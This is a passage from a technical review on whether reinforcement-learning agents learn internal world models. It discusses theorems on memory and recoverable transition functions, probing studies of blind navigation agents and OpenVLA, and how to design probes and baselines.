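Nayebi mentions two other papers from 2026 that extend the recovery results: *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs* by Khetarpal and colleagues, and *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* by Harwood, Faustino and Altair. He describes both as being about explicit recovery in fully observed environments. By that description, neither bears on what an agent must remember.

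### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi's results on partial observability support Claim 4. He uses *tests* in place of hidden states. A test consists of a series of actions and a possible result, such as "open the left-hand door and find the tiger". The agent bets on whether the result will occur given its history, which it can use only through its memory.

In the tiger game, suppose one agent hears two growls from the left, and another hears two from the right and then one from the left. Both histories end with a growl from the left, but the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 after the first and 0.15 after the second. An agent that remembers only the latest growl is in the same memory state after both histories, so it must bet the same way, and one of the two bets is bad. Whatever mixture of bets it chooses, its regret averages at least 0.41 over the two histories.

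The general theorem multiplies this kind of penalty by how often the evaluation draws such a pair of histories along with a test that separates them. If that happens in one draw out of ten, any agent whose memory merges these histories has an average regret of at least 0.041, so an agent that does better must keep them distinct. The theorem only requires agents to remember distinctions that the tests use. One growl from the left and two growls from the left lead to the same bet on the tiger's position, so the agent doesn't need to remember the number of growls for this test.

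For the same reason, simple bets can't reveal a whole belief. Nayebi proves this with an environment that works like a covered coin. The coin has probability r of being heads, and the next step uncovers it for good. Each possible bet has the same best answer whether r is 0.6, 0.9 or any other value above one half. To recover r, the researcher must vary the stakes by letting the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with different known chances of winning. In the tiger game, an agent offered a lottery that wins 90% of the time should take it after one growl from the left, but take the bet after two. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi's upper bound on the typical (root-mean-square) error of the recovered probability is 0.05 for an agent with no regret and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%. Varying the stakes plays the same role as varying the games in Wentworth's repaired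 theorem, but Nayebi's version does not require the agent to be optimal.

### Recovering a model from values

Many model-free agents learn action values, which contain more information than the choices they lead to. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when action values determine the transition function.

When Q-learning succeeds, each action's value equals the expected sum of the reward on reaching the next state and the discounted value from there on. Letcher and colleagues keep these values fixed and adjust a candidate transition function until the same equation holds, a procedure they call *P-learning*.

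Many models of the environment may fit an agent's values for a single goal. Suppose an action can lead to three states, worth 1, 2 and 3, and the action's value is 2. It might always lead to the second state, or it might lead to the first and third equally often. A *value-equivalent* model gives the right values but may predict the wrong states. A second goal, for which the states are worth 0, 1 and 0, distinguishes the two cases, because the action's value is then 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the environment is known to be deterministic, one goal is enough here, because only one state is worth 2.

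The theorems follow the same pattern for exact values and finite environments. In a deterministic environment, a single goal is usually enough to determine the model if no two states have the same value. In a stochastic environment, their conditions require at least as many goals as there are states. With too few goals, P-learning still returns a model, but it depends partly on the researcher's initial guess.

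In practice, fewer goals sometimes sufficed. Letcher and colleagues report recovering a nearly perfect model of FourRooms, a small maze, from one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, they trained agents on four goals that concerned only position. The recovered model was also accurate about velocity, and policies trained entirely inside it were nearly optimal on goals that required particular velocities. Across agents, performance and the accuracy of the recovered model had a rank correlation of 0.98. This is partly expected because the procedure derives the model from the same values that guide the agent's actions.

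These results are better evidence about model-free training than the experiment with model-based agents, because no part of these agents was trained to predict the environment. P-learning shows that the values, together with the reward function and the policy, contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. But it does a good deal of computation that the agent never does, so it doesn't show whether the network itself represents the transition function.

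### Two gaps between these theorems and a probe

Most of the agents that researchers have probed learned one task with one reward, but the theorems behind Claim 3 concern agents that can handle many goals. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a deterministic policy for one task can be written as a list of 20 choices, each from five options. That list holds at most 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits, while the transition function has 2,000 entries. An agent trained only to reach one exit of a maze has to know the best move from each square, and its policy may be the same whether or not the far side has a shortcut that doesn't help it reach that exit. A probe that finds no map in such an agent does not contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't apply to it.

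Claim 4 carries over to single tasks more easily, because one only has to work out which histories the task requires the agent to distinguish. There may be very few.

The other gap is that information inferred from an agent's behavior may not be decodable from its activations. Claim 3 concerns what an observer could infer from the agent's answers to many goals. For each goal, the network has to compute only one action, so no single set of activations has to contain the transition probability. The information may be spread through the network's weights and recoverable only by comparing the answers. The activations may not even contain the agent's location, as in Cifuentes's partially observable case.

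Claim 4 does concern memory, but like Wentworth's theorem it does not guarantee that the distinctions are easy to decode. Suppose a memory has two units, each either on or off, and the tiger is on the left exactly when the two units agree. The memory identifies the tiger's door perfectly, but a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. Nayebi shows that two agents with almost no regret must make the same distinctions if their memories hold nothing beyond what the tests require. They can still encode those distinctions in completely different ways.

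The methods can also disagree in the other direction. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have a good model but plan badly with it, in which case its choices would reveal little about the model and a probe might reveal more.

### What would count for or against each claim

| Claim | Support | Premises | What a probe should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
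| 1. A designer can build an optimal controller on a model or belief state | Åström; Smallwood and Sondik; Kaelbling and colleagues | The designer knows the environment's probabilities and wants the highest expected reward | No prediction | Only an error in the proof |
| 2. An observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model | Virgo and colleagues | Deterministic system; the observer chooses the goal and the boundary of the agent | No prediction | Only an error in the proof |
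| 3. The policy of an agent competent at many goals determines the transition function | Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes; Nayebi; for action values, Letcher and colleagues | Low regret on many goals that take several steps | No direct prediction; questioning the policy should recover the transition function | An error in the proof; the claim does not apply to agents that fail the premises |
| 4. A competent agent's memory keeps apart the histories its tasks require it to keep apart | Nayebi; Wentworth | Low regret; memory is the only route from the past to the action | Those histories differ in memory, perhaps not linearly; other histories may not differ | An error in the proof; an apparent exception means that a premise fails |
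| 5. The agent holds a decodable model and uses it to choose actions | The popular reading of Conant and Ashby | None that its supporters agree on | The state, and ideally the transition function, with changes to it altering behaviour as predicted | One capable agent that clearly lacks such a model |

No experiment can refute a proved theorem. If an agent's behaviour seems to contradict Claim 3 or Claim 4, some premise must be false for that agent, and it is useful to find out which one. Suppose a robot sees a signal on its left or right, waits in the dark, and then correctly turns towards the side where the signal was. If a researcher finds that its memory is the same in both cases, the likely explanation is that the robot leaned to one side while waiting and used its posture to choose which way to turn. In that case, the premise that memory is the only route from past to action is false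 for this robot.

Claim 5 has no such protection, because one capable agent without a model would refute it. For the counterexample to be clear, the agent must be good at the task, and the researchers must show that their probe could have found a model, for example by finding one with the same method in another agent. A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that the task was too easy to need a model. But this narrows the claim from "every capable controller" to "every controller capable of certain things", and the defender then has to say which things. Claims 3 and 4 are precise answers to that question.

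A positive result can still be evidence that a particular agent holds a model and uses it. The strength of that evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the agent holds and uses a model, divided by its probability if the agent doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the prior probability is 50% throughout.

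| | Chance that the probe succeeds if the agent uses a model | Chance that it succeeds if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a model after a success | Probability of a model after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can see the state | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| The state is hidden, and the probe must beat strong baselines | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% | 18% |

When the agent can see the state, a successful probe is very weak evidence, and a failure would be more informative. When the state is hidden and the baselines are strong, a success is hard to explain without something like a model, and one such result raises the probability from 50% to 89%. Ten independent successes with a visible state would raise it only to 63%.

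## Choosing a task that can test the claim: maps in blind navigation agents

A useful task hides the variable of interest from the agent's current observation, because decoding a state the agent can see is very weak evidence that it models its world. In noughts and crosses, a probe would often decode the board even from an untrained network, because the board is the network's input.

The designer should not build the variable into the network or its training either. Some networks contain memory cells arranged like a floor plan, and some training methods add a second objective to the reward, such as predicting the agent's own position. If a probe then finds a map or a position, the designer's method worked, but we still don't know whether reward alone would have produced either.

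It also helps if an agent could do well without a model, because otherwise the task cannot test Claim 5. If remembering a fact is the only way to succeed, a probe that finds the fact merely illustrates Claim 4. A model should still offer some advantage, or training would not favour it. Finally, the tests should use environments that the agent did not encounter in training, because in a familiar environment the weights could store the right route and the memory could hold very little.

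### Blind agents in unfamiliar buildings

In the best-known study that meets these conditions, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate 3D scans of real houses without vision. Each episode starts the agent at a random spot and gives it the coordinates of a target, for instance 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target in at most 2,000 steps.

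The agent has no camera or sense of touch. Its only sensor reports its position and heading relative to the start, without error. Because position is an input, decoding it would not show that the agent models its world. The hidden part of the state is where the building's walls and furniture stand.

The network is a standard recurrent network, an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. At each step it receives the target, its position and heading, its last action and a signal indicating when the target is close. Its memory consists of 3,072 numbers, and nothing in the architecture resembles a grid or a plan. Training took about two billion steps in 483 scanned scenes. The reward at each step was the reduction in the length of the shortest walkable route to the target, minus a small time penalty, and the agent received a bonus for stopping in the right place. The simulator needs the floor plan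 to calculate this reward, so training does carry information about layouts. But the reward is never an input to the network, and the agent gets no reward during tests.

Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent on 1,008 episodes in 18 new scenes. They measured how often it reached the target and how efficient its path was. The efficiency score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, or zero if the agent fails.

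| Navigator | Reached the target | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following rule, told which way to turn at each wall | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera, trained on more buildings | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The wall-following rule heads straight for the target until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it gets past. It keeps no record of the building but always reaches the target, so the task doesn't strictly require a map. The rule is not a fair comparison for the blind agent, because someone who knows the layout tells it whether to go left or right. The blind agent gets no such hint and is still more efficient. That advantage could come from a map of the building it is in, or from general habits that suit most buildings.

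The blind agent follows walls too, and spends most of an episode near one. Wijmans and colleagues concluded that it does this because it doesn't know the building. When they trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents took nearly the shortest route every time (99% efficiency) and did not follow walls, but they failed every episode in other buildings.

### What the memory holds, and for how long

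An agent that tries to move forward and finds its position almost unchanged has probably hit something. A linear classifier could tell from the agent's memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on new data, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Plotted in two dimensions, the values of these ten formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for successful forward moves, and two for turns. But an agent could register a collision at the last step without keeping any map of the building.

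To measure how far back the agent's memory matters, Wijmans and colleagues wiped it at each step and rebuilt it from only the last *k* observations. With *k* = 1 the agent almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until *k* reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This measurement is rough because the agent was not trained with its memory wiped, so the researchers also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit. These did better than the original agent at the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they fell short of an agent with unlimited memory. Experience from hundreds of steps earlier therefore improves the agent's choices, though the figure of 1,000 is less certain.

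### A second agent with the first one's memory

Wijmans and colleagues next tested whether another agent could use the memory. After the first agent had reached its target, they started a second agent at the original starting point, with the first agent's final memory instead of a blank one, and sent it to the same target. They call this second agent a "probe", although it is a navigator, not a classifier. It had the same architecture and sensors as the first agent, and learned from its own rewards how to use the inherited memory. Its training did not change the first agent.

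The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, but only part of that gap comes from the inherited memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, 13 points below those with the real one. They still beat the first agent, partly because the scoring leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. Another control used the memory of an untrained network that the experimenters had moved along the first agent's path, and it was no better than an empty memory. So an LSTM has to learn to store useful information about a building.

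The inherited memory helped equally on the return trip, from the target to the start. It even helped a second agent that had no position sensor. That agent could often complete trips of up to 5 metres using the memory and its last action.

### Decoding a floor plan

In their most direct test, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a map of the building from the first agent's final memory. This decoder, which is much larger than a linear probe, turns the memory's 3,072 numbers into a 96-by-96 grid and marks each cell as walkable or not. They scored it only on places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, in buildings that neither the agent nor the decoder had encountered in training.

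The score, *intersection over union*, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Predictions from the trained agent's memory averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% for predictions from an untrained network's memory of the same kind of path. If the two regions are the same size, a score of 32.5% means they share about half of their area, and 12.5% means they share about a fifth. Wijmans and colleagues then repeated the test on agents with a depth camera, in a different set of buildings.

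| Agent | Measure | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Intersection over union | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| With depth camera | Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| With depth camera | Accuracy, averaged over walkable and blocked cells | 61.8% | 53.1% |

For the agents that could see, the two measures conflict on whether training helped. The untrained network's score of 42.9% is higher than the blind agent's, but the buildings differ, so the comparison is rough. A depth camera sends a picture of the surroundings through the network at every step, and even a network with random weights preserves some of it. This is the noughts-and-crosses problem in a more realistic setting. Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that map-building appears only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can look at a wall has less need to remember it, or may store something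 sparser, such as which rooms connect.

### A map, or a tidied record of the route?

The agent could not have used landmarks, because it cannot sense them. It also could not have memorised the test buildings. The untrained controls show that the result depends on learning, and the return trip shows that the agent's memory is more than a list of actions to replay.

Two other explanations remain possible. First, the decoder may be relying on what its own training data taught it about how buildings usually look. When the agent had walked beside one wall, for example, the decoder drew another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that drawing unvisited places takes this general knowledge as well as the agent's memory. Second, the memory may hold only a record of the trip. That record would be enough if a decoder given a plain list of the agent's past locations and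 collisions drew equally good plans, but they did not run this test.

The other explanation is that the second agent benefits from a route with the mistakes removed. Wijmans and colleagues found that the blind agent's memory is selective. They trained other networks to predict from this memory where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a network given the memory from a different episode. But the errors were larger for positions on *excursions*, where the agent had gone out and come back in a loop. Of 216 sampled episodes, 62% contained at least one excursion, and the average excursion took 101 steps. If the memory keeps the useful parts of the route and loses the detours, a second agent could follow what is left and arrive sooner without a map.

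However, the second agent sometimes crossed ground that the first had never visited. Among episodes in which the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. The averages may hide some large shortcuts, but 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step, so much of the effect could be cutting corners. Starting the second agent in another room, or giving it a new target, would better test whether it has a map or only a tidied version of the first route, but Wijmans and colleagues used only the original two endpoints. They define a map loosely, as a spatial representation that allows intelligent behaviour such as shortcuts, and say their results don't meet the stricter definition of a "cognitive map" in neuroscience, which requires the ability to navigate from any starting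 point without being told where it is.

### Which claims the blind agents reach

The study has no bearing on Claims 1 and 2, and it doesn't test Claim 3. The agent pursues many goals, but each is a single place to reach, and nobody inferred the building's transition function from its choices.

The study illustrates Claim 4 well. The task makes it useful for the agent to remember whether a wall blocks the direct way, but not how it got out of a dead end, and its memory seems to reflect this difference. The theorem allows such selectivity, but the popular version of the good regulator claim would not lead anyone to expect it. The theorem's premise of low regret remains unchecked, because nobody knows how efficient a perfect blind agent would be in an unfamiliar building, and the sighted agent's 83% is not the right standard.

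The results partly support claim 5. When moves have no noise, a map of the walkable floor determines where each move will lead, so decoding the map comes closer to finding a transition function than decoding a position would. There is strong evidence that the agent uses its long memory, since shortening that memory harms its performance. The evidence that it uses the decoded map is indirect, because the second agent was itself trained to read the memory. Wijmans and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say they cannot fully explain how the agent builds or uses its map. They also suggest that mapping may be a natural solution for any navigating agent, but experiments on one kind of network in houses, with perfect sensors and a flat floor, cannot establish that.

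### Agents that can see their surroundings

A year earlier, in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) had probed agents with cameras in simulated rooms. One group had to find a named object, while the other had to reach a given point and, like the blind agents, had a sensor for locating it. The probes were sets of small decision trees that read the 512 units of each network's memory. To give all the networks comparable experience, the researchers moved every agent along the same routes, steered by a person who bumped into things on purpose.

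Dwivedi and colleagues used probes to predict whether each nearby spot was reachable (free of obstacles). The probes could often do this for the point-reaching agents, which succeeded in about 90% of episodes, but they could also do it from the memories of untrained networks. When the researchers replaced the target sensor's signal with noise, the probes still did as well on one untrained network as on its trained counterpart, because the untrained network's image-processing layers were pretrained on photographs. When they blanked out the images instead, the spots behind the agent became the easiest to predict, probably because the agent had just come from there. In both cases the information was already in the input or one step away from it.

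The object-finding task was harder, and the best agent succeeded only 46% of the time. Its memory predicted reachability better than the untrained networks' did, but mainly for spots in front of the agent, which the camera could see. The probes recovered the agent's distance from its starting point no better from its memory than from an untrained network's. They also did poorly at detecting collisions, which a simple classifier had detected almost perfectly from the blind agent's memory. Because the probes differ, the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that agents store information their senses do not supply.

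Dwivedi and colleagues also fixed selected units at their average activity to see whether performance fell. In the point-reaching agents, disabling the 50 units most informative about reachability changed almost nothing. Either the agents hardly used that information or they also had it in other units. Disabling the 50 units most informative about distance from the start reduced success almost to zero. But six of those units also encoded distance to the target, and disabling those six alone drastically reduced performance. The probe had picked out these six units for distance from the start, but the agents depended on them for distance to the target.

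### Newer agents in mazes, on a robot and in a foraging world

In an experiment similar to the blind study, Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent on small random mazes where it could see only the nine squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start with its memory intact, so it could improve its route. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

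Li and Liu turned each path into a small image and looked for combinations of memory units that correlated with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest pairs all had correlations above 0.8. When they overwrote the agent's memory with the states from the best route, the agent typically settled on a successful route after about 50 steps instead of 250. They conclude that the agent had formed a compact world model. But they compared the memory with the agent's own path, not with the maze's layout. In any agent that works, memory that determines the moves will correlate with the path. Giving an agent the states from the best route also nearly gives it the answer. The doubt about maps and tidied routes is therefore stronger here.

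*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) examined the question in 262 episodes with a fast-moving physical robot. It found elements of the scene's structure in the robot's memory, along with evidence of fairly precise plans over a limited horizon. The robot can sense its surroundings, so the study adds realism but does not repeat the blind study's main control.

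*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents ForageWorld, the most ambitious of the 2025 tasks. The agent lives on a 96-by-96 grid and sees a 9-by-11 window. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Food comes in patches that run out and slowly refill, predators roam near the patches, and the layout changes every episode. The agent is a model-free recurrent network with 512 memory units.

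The agent explores in widening loops from its starting point, then moves directly between food patches it has already found. Across 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, agents favoured those they had visited recently and those where they had seen more food, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators. A linear probe of the agent's memory could predict its position relative to its start, both 50 to 100 steps earlier and 50 to 100 steps later, better than a baseline that assumed average movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues present this as memory and planning that emerge without a world model.

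However, these agents did not learn from reward alone, because training also included a term that rewarded the network for predicting its own position relative to the start. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this term, the probe's accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions. A later account of the work, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), describes position tracking as the "one domain-specific modification" and still treats the decoding of future positions as a strong sign of planning, because no part of the training required a plan. But a position signal could explain some of this decoding. The arena has edges and the agent often returns to its start, so an agent far to the east is likely to be further west later, whether or not it has planned the trip.

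ForageWorld thus hides the position but fails the requirement that the designer not supply it. The version without the extra term meets that requirement, and its results count against the idea that reward alone will produce whatever representation is useful. Position was useful in large arenas, since agents trained without the term did worse there, yet these agents did not develop a position signal that a linear probe could read. They may have stored position in some other form. They also do not refute Claim 5, which would take a capable agent without a model, because they were weaker in the arenas where position mattered.

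## Building the probe and the baselines it must beat

A good task makes an informative result possible, but the result also depends on how the researcher builds the probe and which baselines it must beat.

In an invented example, a robot watches someone put a key in one of four drawers, drives down a corridor to fetch a parcel, then returns and opens a drawer. It earns a reward only if that drawer contains the key. The key goes into the top drawer 40% of the time and into each of the others 20% of the time. In the corridor, the robot's camera shows only walls. A researcher wants to know whether, at that point, the robot's memory encodes which drawer contains the key.

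### Choosing the variable, the layer and the moment

The variable should be hidden from the current observation. It should also vary, because a probe can predict a nearly constant variable by guessing. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) labelled 308 variables, such as enemy positions, in 22 video games and excluded from probing any with an entropy below 0.6.

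The task should also require the variable, since under Claim 4 an agent may forget anything else. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, probed agents that had to steer small hidden state machines into a winning state. To check whether the probe was penalising harmless forgetting, Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best actions for every number of steps remaining, then scored the probe again and found that none of the verdicts changed.

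In a recurrent agent, the researcher should record the memory vector just after the agent processes the current observation. Larger networks have dozens of layers, and trying them all and reporting the best result gives the probe extra chances to succeed by luck. Allchin avoids this in tests on language models by choosing the layer on one set of episodes and reporting the score on another.

The timing of the probe matters because early in an episode the input may still contain the answer. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained networks to navigate a small grid after seeing only its starting layout. They never probed the first step, when the input contained the true layout. In the key example, the researcher should likewise wait until the robot is in the corridor before probing.

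### Splitting the data and scoring the probe

Besides whole episodes, the researcher should hold out whole buildings or mazes if the layout varies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes a similar precaution when probing language models as they reason, keeping all the activations from one question on the same side of the split because they are strongly correlated.

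Suppose the probe names the right drawer 70% of the time. Always guessing the top drawer would be right 40% of the time, so this is the majority rate. *Probe recovery*, in Allchin's definition, is the probe's gain over the majority rate as a share of the largest possible gain:

recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

If the key had been in the top drawer 70% of the time, the same accuracy would have given a recovery of 0.

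A recovery of 1 may be impossible. In Allchin's tasks, the agent's observations determine the hidden state exactly, but in the tiger game no probe can be right more than 85% of the time after one growl. With a majority rate of 50%, the highest possible recovery there is 0.70. If the environment's probabilities are known, the researcher can compute the correct belief and use its score as the upper limit.

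Recovery can also mislead when one answer is very common. Suppose a door is locked on 10% of steps, and a probe correctly identifies 80% of the locked cases and 90% of the unlocked ones. Its accuracy is 0.89, below the majority rate of 0.90, so its recovery is −0.10, even though it clearly detects locked doors. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each answer, is 0.85 for this probe and 0.50 for one that always answers "unlocked". Allchin reports both measures.

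For a continuous variable such as position, researchers usually report R², the share of the variable's variation that the probe predicts. Always predicting the average gives an R² of about 0, and worse predictions give a negative value.

### What each baseline rules out

Comparing the probe with the majority rate rules out only one mistake, crediting the network for accuracy the probe could get by always guessing the most common answer. The table shows invented results for other comparisons in the key example.

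| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Recovery | Mistake that the comparison catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the top drawer) | 0.40 | 0 | Crediting the network for a common answer |
| The present camera image | 0.43 | 0.05 | Crediting memory for what the agent can see |
| The last ten observations and actions | 0.46 | 0.10 | Crediting the network for what a simple record reveals |
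| Memory of an untrained network | 0.52 | 0.20 | Crediting training for what the architecture does anyway |
| Memory of the trained agent, with shuffled labels | 0.40 | 0 | Missing a leak between training and test data |
| **Memory of the trained agent** | **0.70** | **0.50** | |
| Memory of the same network, trained to name the drawer | 0.94 | 0.90 | Blaming training for a limit of the architecture |

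A probe can recover a lot of information from an untrained network. In Anand and colleagues' Atari games, where most of the variables are visible on the screen, a linear probe of an untrained image network had an average F1 score of 0.44. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the probe misses cases or raises false alarms.) Always guessing the most common value scored 0.14, and a network of the same design trained on the correct answers scored 0.82, so the untrained network covered 44% of the distance between the two. For a recurrent agent, the researcher should feed the untrained network the trained agent's observations and actions, as Wijmans and colleagues did, so that both networks receive the same inputs.

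An agent computes its memory from what it has observed and done, so a strong enough probe of the full history would always do at least as well as a probe of the memory. The informative baseline gives the raw history, or part of it, to the same kind of small probe used on the memory. If that probe does as well on the history as on the memory, the network may have stored its history without working anything out from it.

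A simple rule can also serve as a baseline. On their grid, Yun and colleagues compared probes of the network that saw only the starting layout with a rule that assumes nothing has moved since the start. The figures for the agent's location are accuracies, and the others are average precision scores, all in per cent.

| | Nothing has moved | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 10.2 | 99.5 |
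| Types of object next to the agent | 39.8 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| Types of object on the whole board | 82.2 | 24.4 | 64.4 |

The probe recovers the whole board more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one, but the rule is more accurate still because few objects ever move. The results for the agent's location and surroundings are stronger evidence that the network updates its representation of the grid. These networks learned from a scripted agent's successful routes, so this evidence does not show what training on reward alone would produce.

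Training a probe on shuffled labels checks the procedure. The probe should do no better than the majority rate on new episodes, and a higher score suggests that information has leaked from the test data. The shuffle should swap labels between whole episodes. The key stays in one drawer throughout an episode, so a probe trained on some steps of a test episode could learn to identify that episode and predict the drawer assigned to it. Shuffling step by step would hide this leak, because the episode would have no consistent label to learn.

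### How powerful the probe should be

We can't use shuffled labels to tell whether a powerful probe has itself computed the variable from stored observations. Shuffling the labels leaves nothing to learn, so even a very powerful probe scores at chance on new episodes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for whether a probe is memorising its labels. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*.

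| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly equally accurate on the real task. But the large one could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer and training on fewer examples both helped, but dropout, a popular way of restraining networks, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer seems better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because probes can identify individual words more easily from the first.

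In the key example, a control task could assign a random drawer to each spot in the corridor and keep the assignments fixed across episodes. A probe that learned these labels would be using the robot's location to look up an answer, so the researcher should distrust its score on the real drawer.

Later work has questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they do not resemble real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that in one case selectivity ranked a probing method last, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that activations may make random labels easier to learn, so a probe's success on them isn't always due to the probe alone.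 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the correct labels can be described given the activations, so that a probe that needs a complicated rule or a lot of data scores worse. Despite these objections, researchers still need to check what a probe can do by itself.

A weak probe can instead miss information that is present, as a linear classifier does with the two-unit memory that identifies the tiger's door perfectly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a real example from DIAMOND, a network that generates video game frames. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while a small nonlinear probe reached 0.91. A researcher using only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the layer did not encode the ball's position. It is safest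 to report both kinds of probe, with a control task for each.

### What the network could have stored, and whose play to record

When a probe finds little, the network may have lacked the capacity to store the variable, or training may not have encouraged it to. Training a network of the same design on the correct answers helps separate these cases. In Allchin's experiments, a recurrent network trained this way identified the hidden state perfectly, even in episodes four times as long as those in training. A reward-trained network of the same design that lacked the state therefore had the capacity to store it but had not learned to. The comparison also requires enough training data. On one 20-state machine, the supervised network fell short with 10,000 examples and was perfect with 104,000.

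The choice of episodes also affects the score. A skilled agent tends to keep its environment in a few favourable states, which makes the state easier to guess. In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent had to track the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by five. Probe recovery was 0.48 on the agent's own play but 0.26 when the same network processed random play. Random play also produces histories that the agent rarely saw in training, however, so a low score there may only show that its memory works badly in unfamiliar situations. Anand and colleagues collected data both from random play and from a trained agent that made a random move on a fifth of its steps, and their comparisons were similar for both. If the two sources give different results, the researcher should report both.

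### OpenVLA: do activations contain more than the input?

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for a transition function inside OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They used 400 episodes (66,931 steps) from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in four groups.

OpenVLA takes images of the scene as input, so decoding the scene from its activations would prove little. Molinari and colleagues instead tried to predict how the scene would change. The network turns each image into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, then processes them through many layers. The probe used the activations at one step to predict the difference between the present embedding and the embedding 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps later. The baseline was a probe given only the present embedding. The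 table shows the R² on test data of the best probe given activations.

| Task group | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goals | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Objects | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial layouts | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The best probe that used activations beat the best embedding probe in all 16 cases, usually by more than the margin of error. Molinari and colleagues say the rise with distance occurs because noise dominates the change over a single step. The middle layers gave the best results. Larger nonlinear probes were never significantly better than linear ones, although 400 episodes may have been too few to train the larger probes well. An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of a world model, and versions trained further on LIBERO showed weaker signs of one than the main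 version did.

Molinari and colleagues also ran permutation tests, which compare a probe's score with its scores on shuffled labels. All 123 probes with a positive R² passed. This shows that the activations are related to later changes in the scene, but the results are far from independent because the probes share the same 400 episodes. The test also can't show that the activations hold more information than the image does. Only the embedding baseline addresses that, and it has two weaknesses.

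- Molinari and colleagues averaged each image's embeddings over all its patches before giving them to the probe. Much of the information about where things are disappears in the average. OpenVLA's layers can combine patches before the averaging, so the activations may do better simply because they keep more of the present image.
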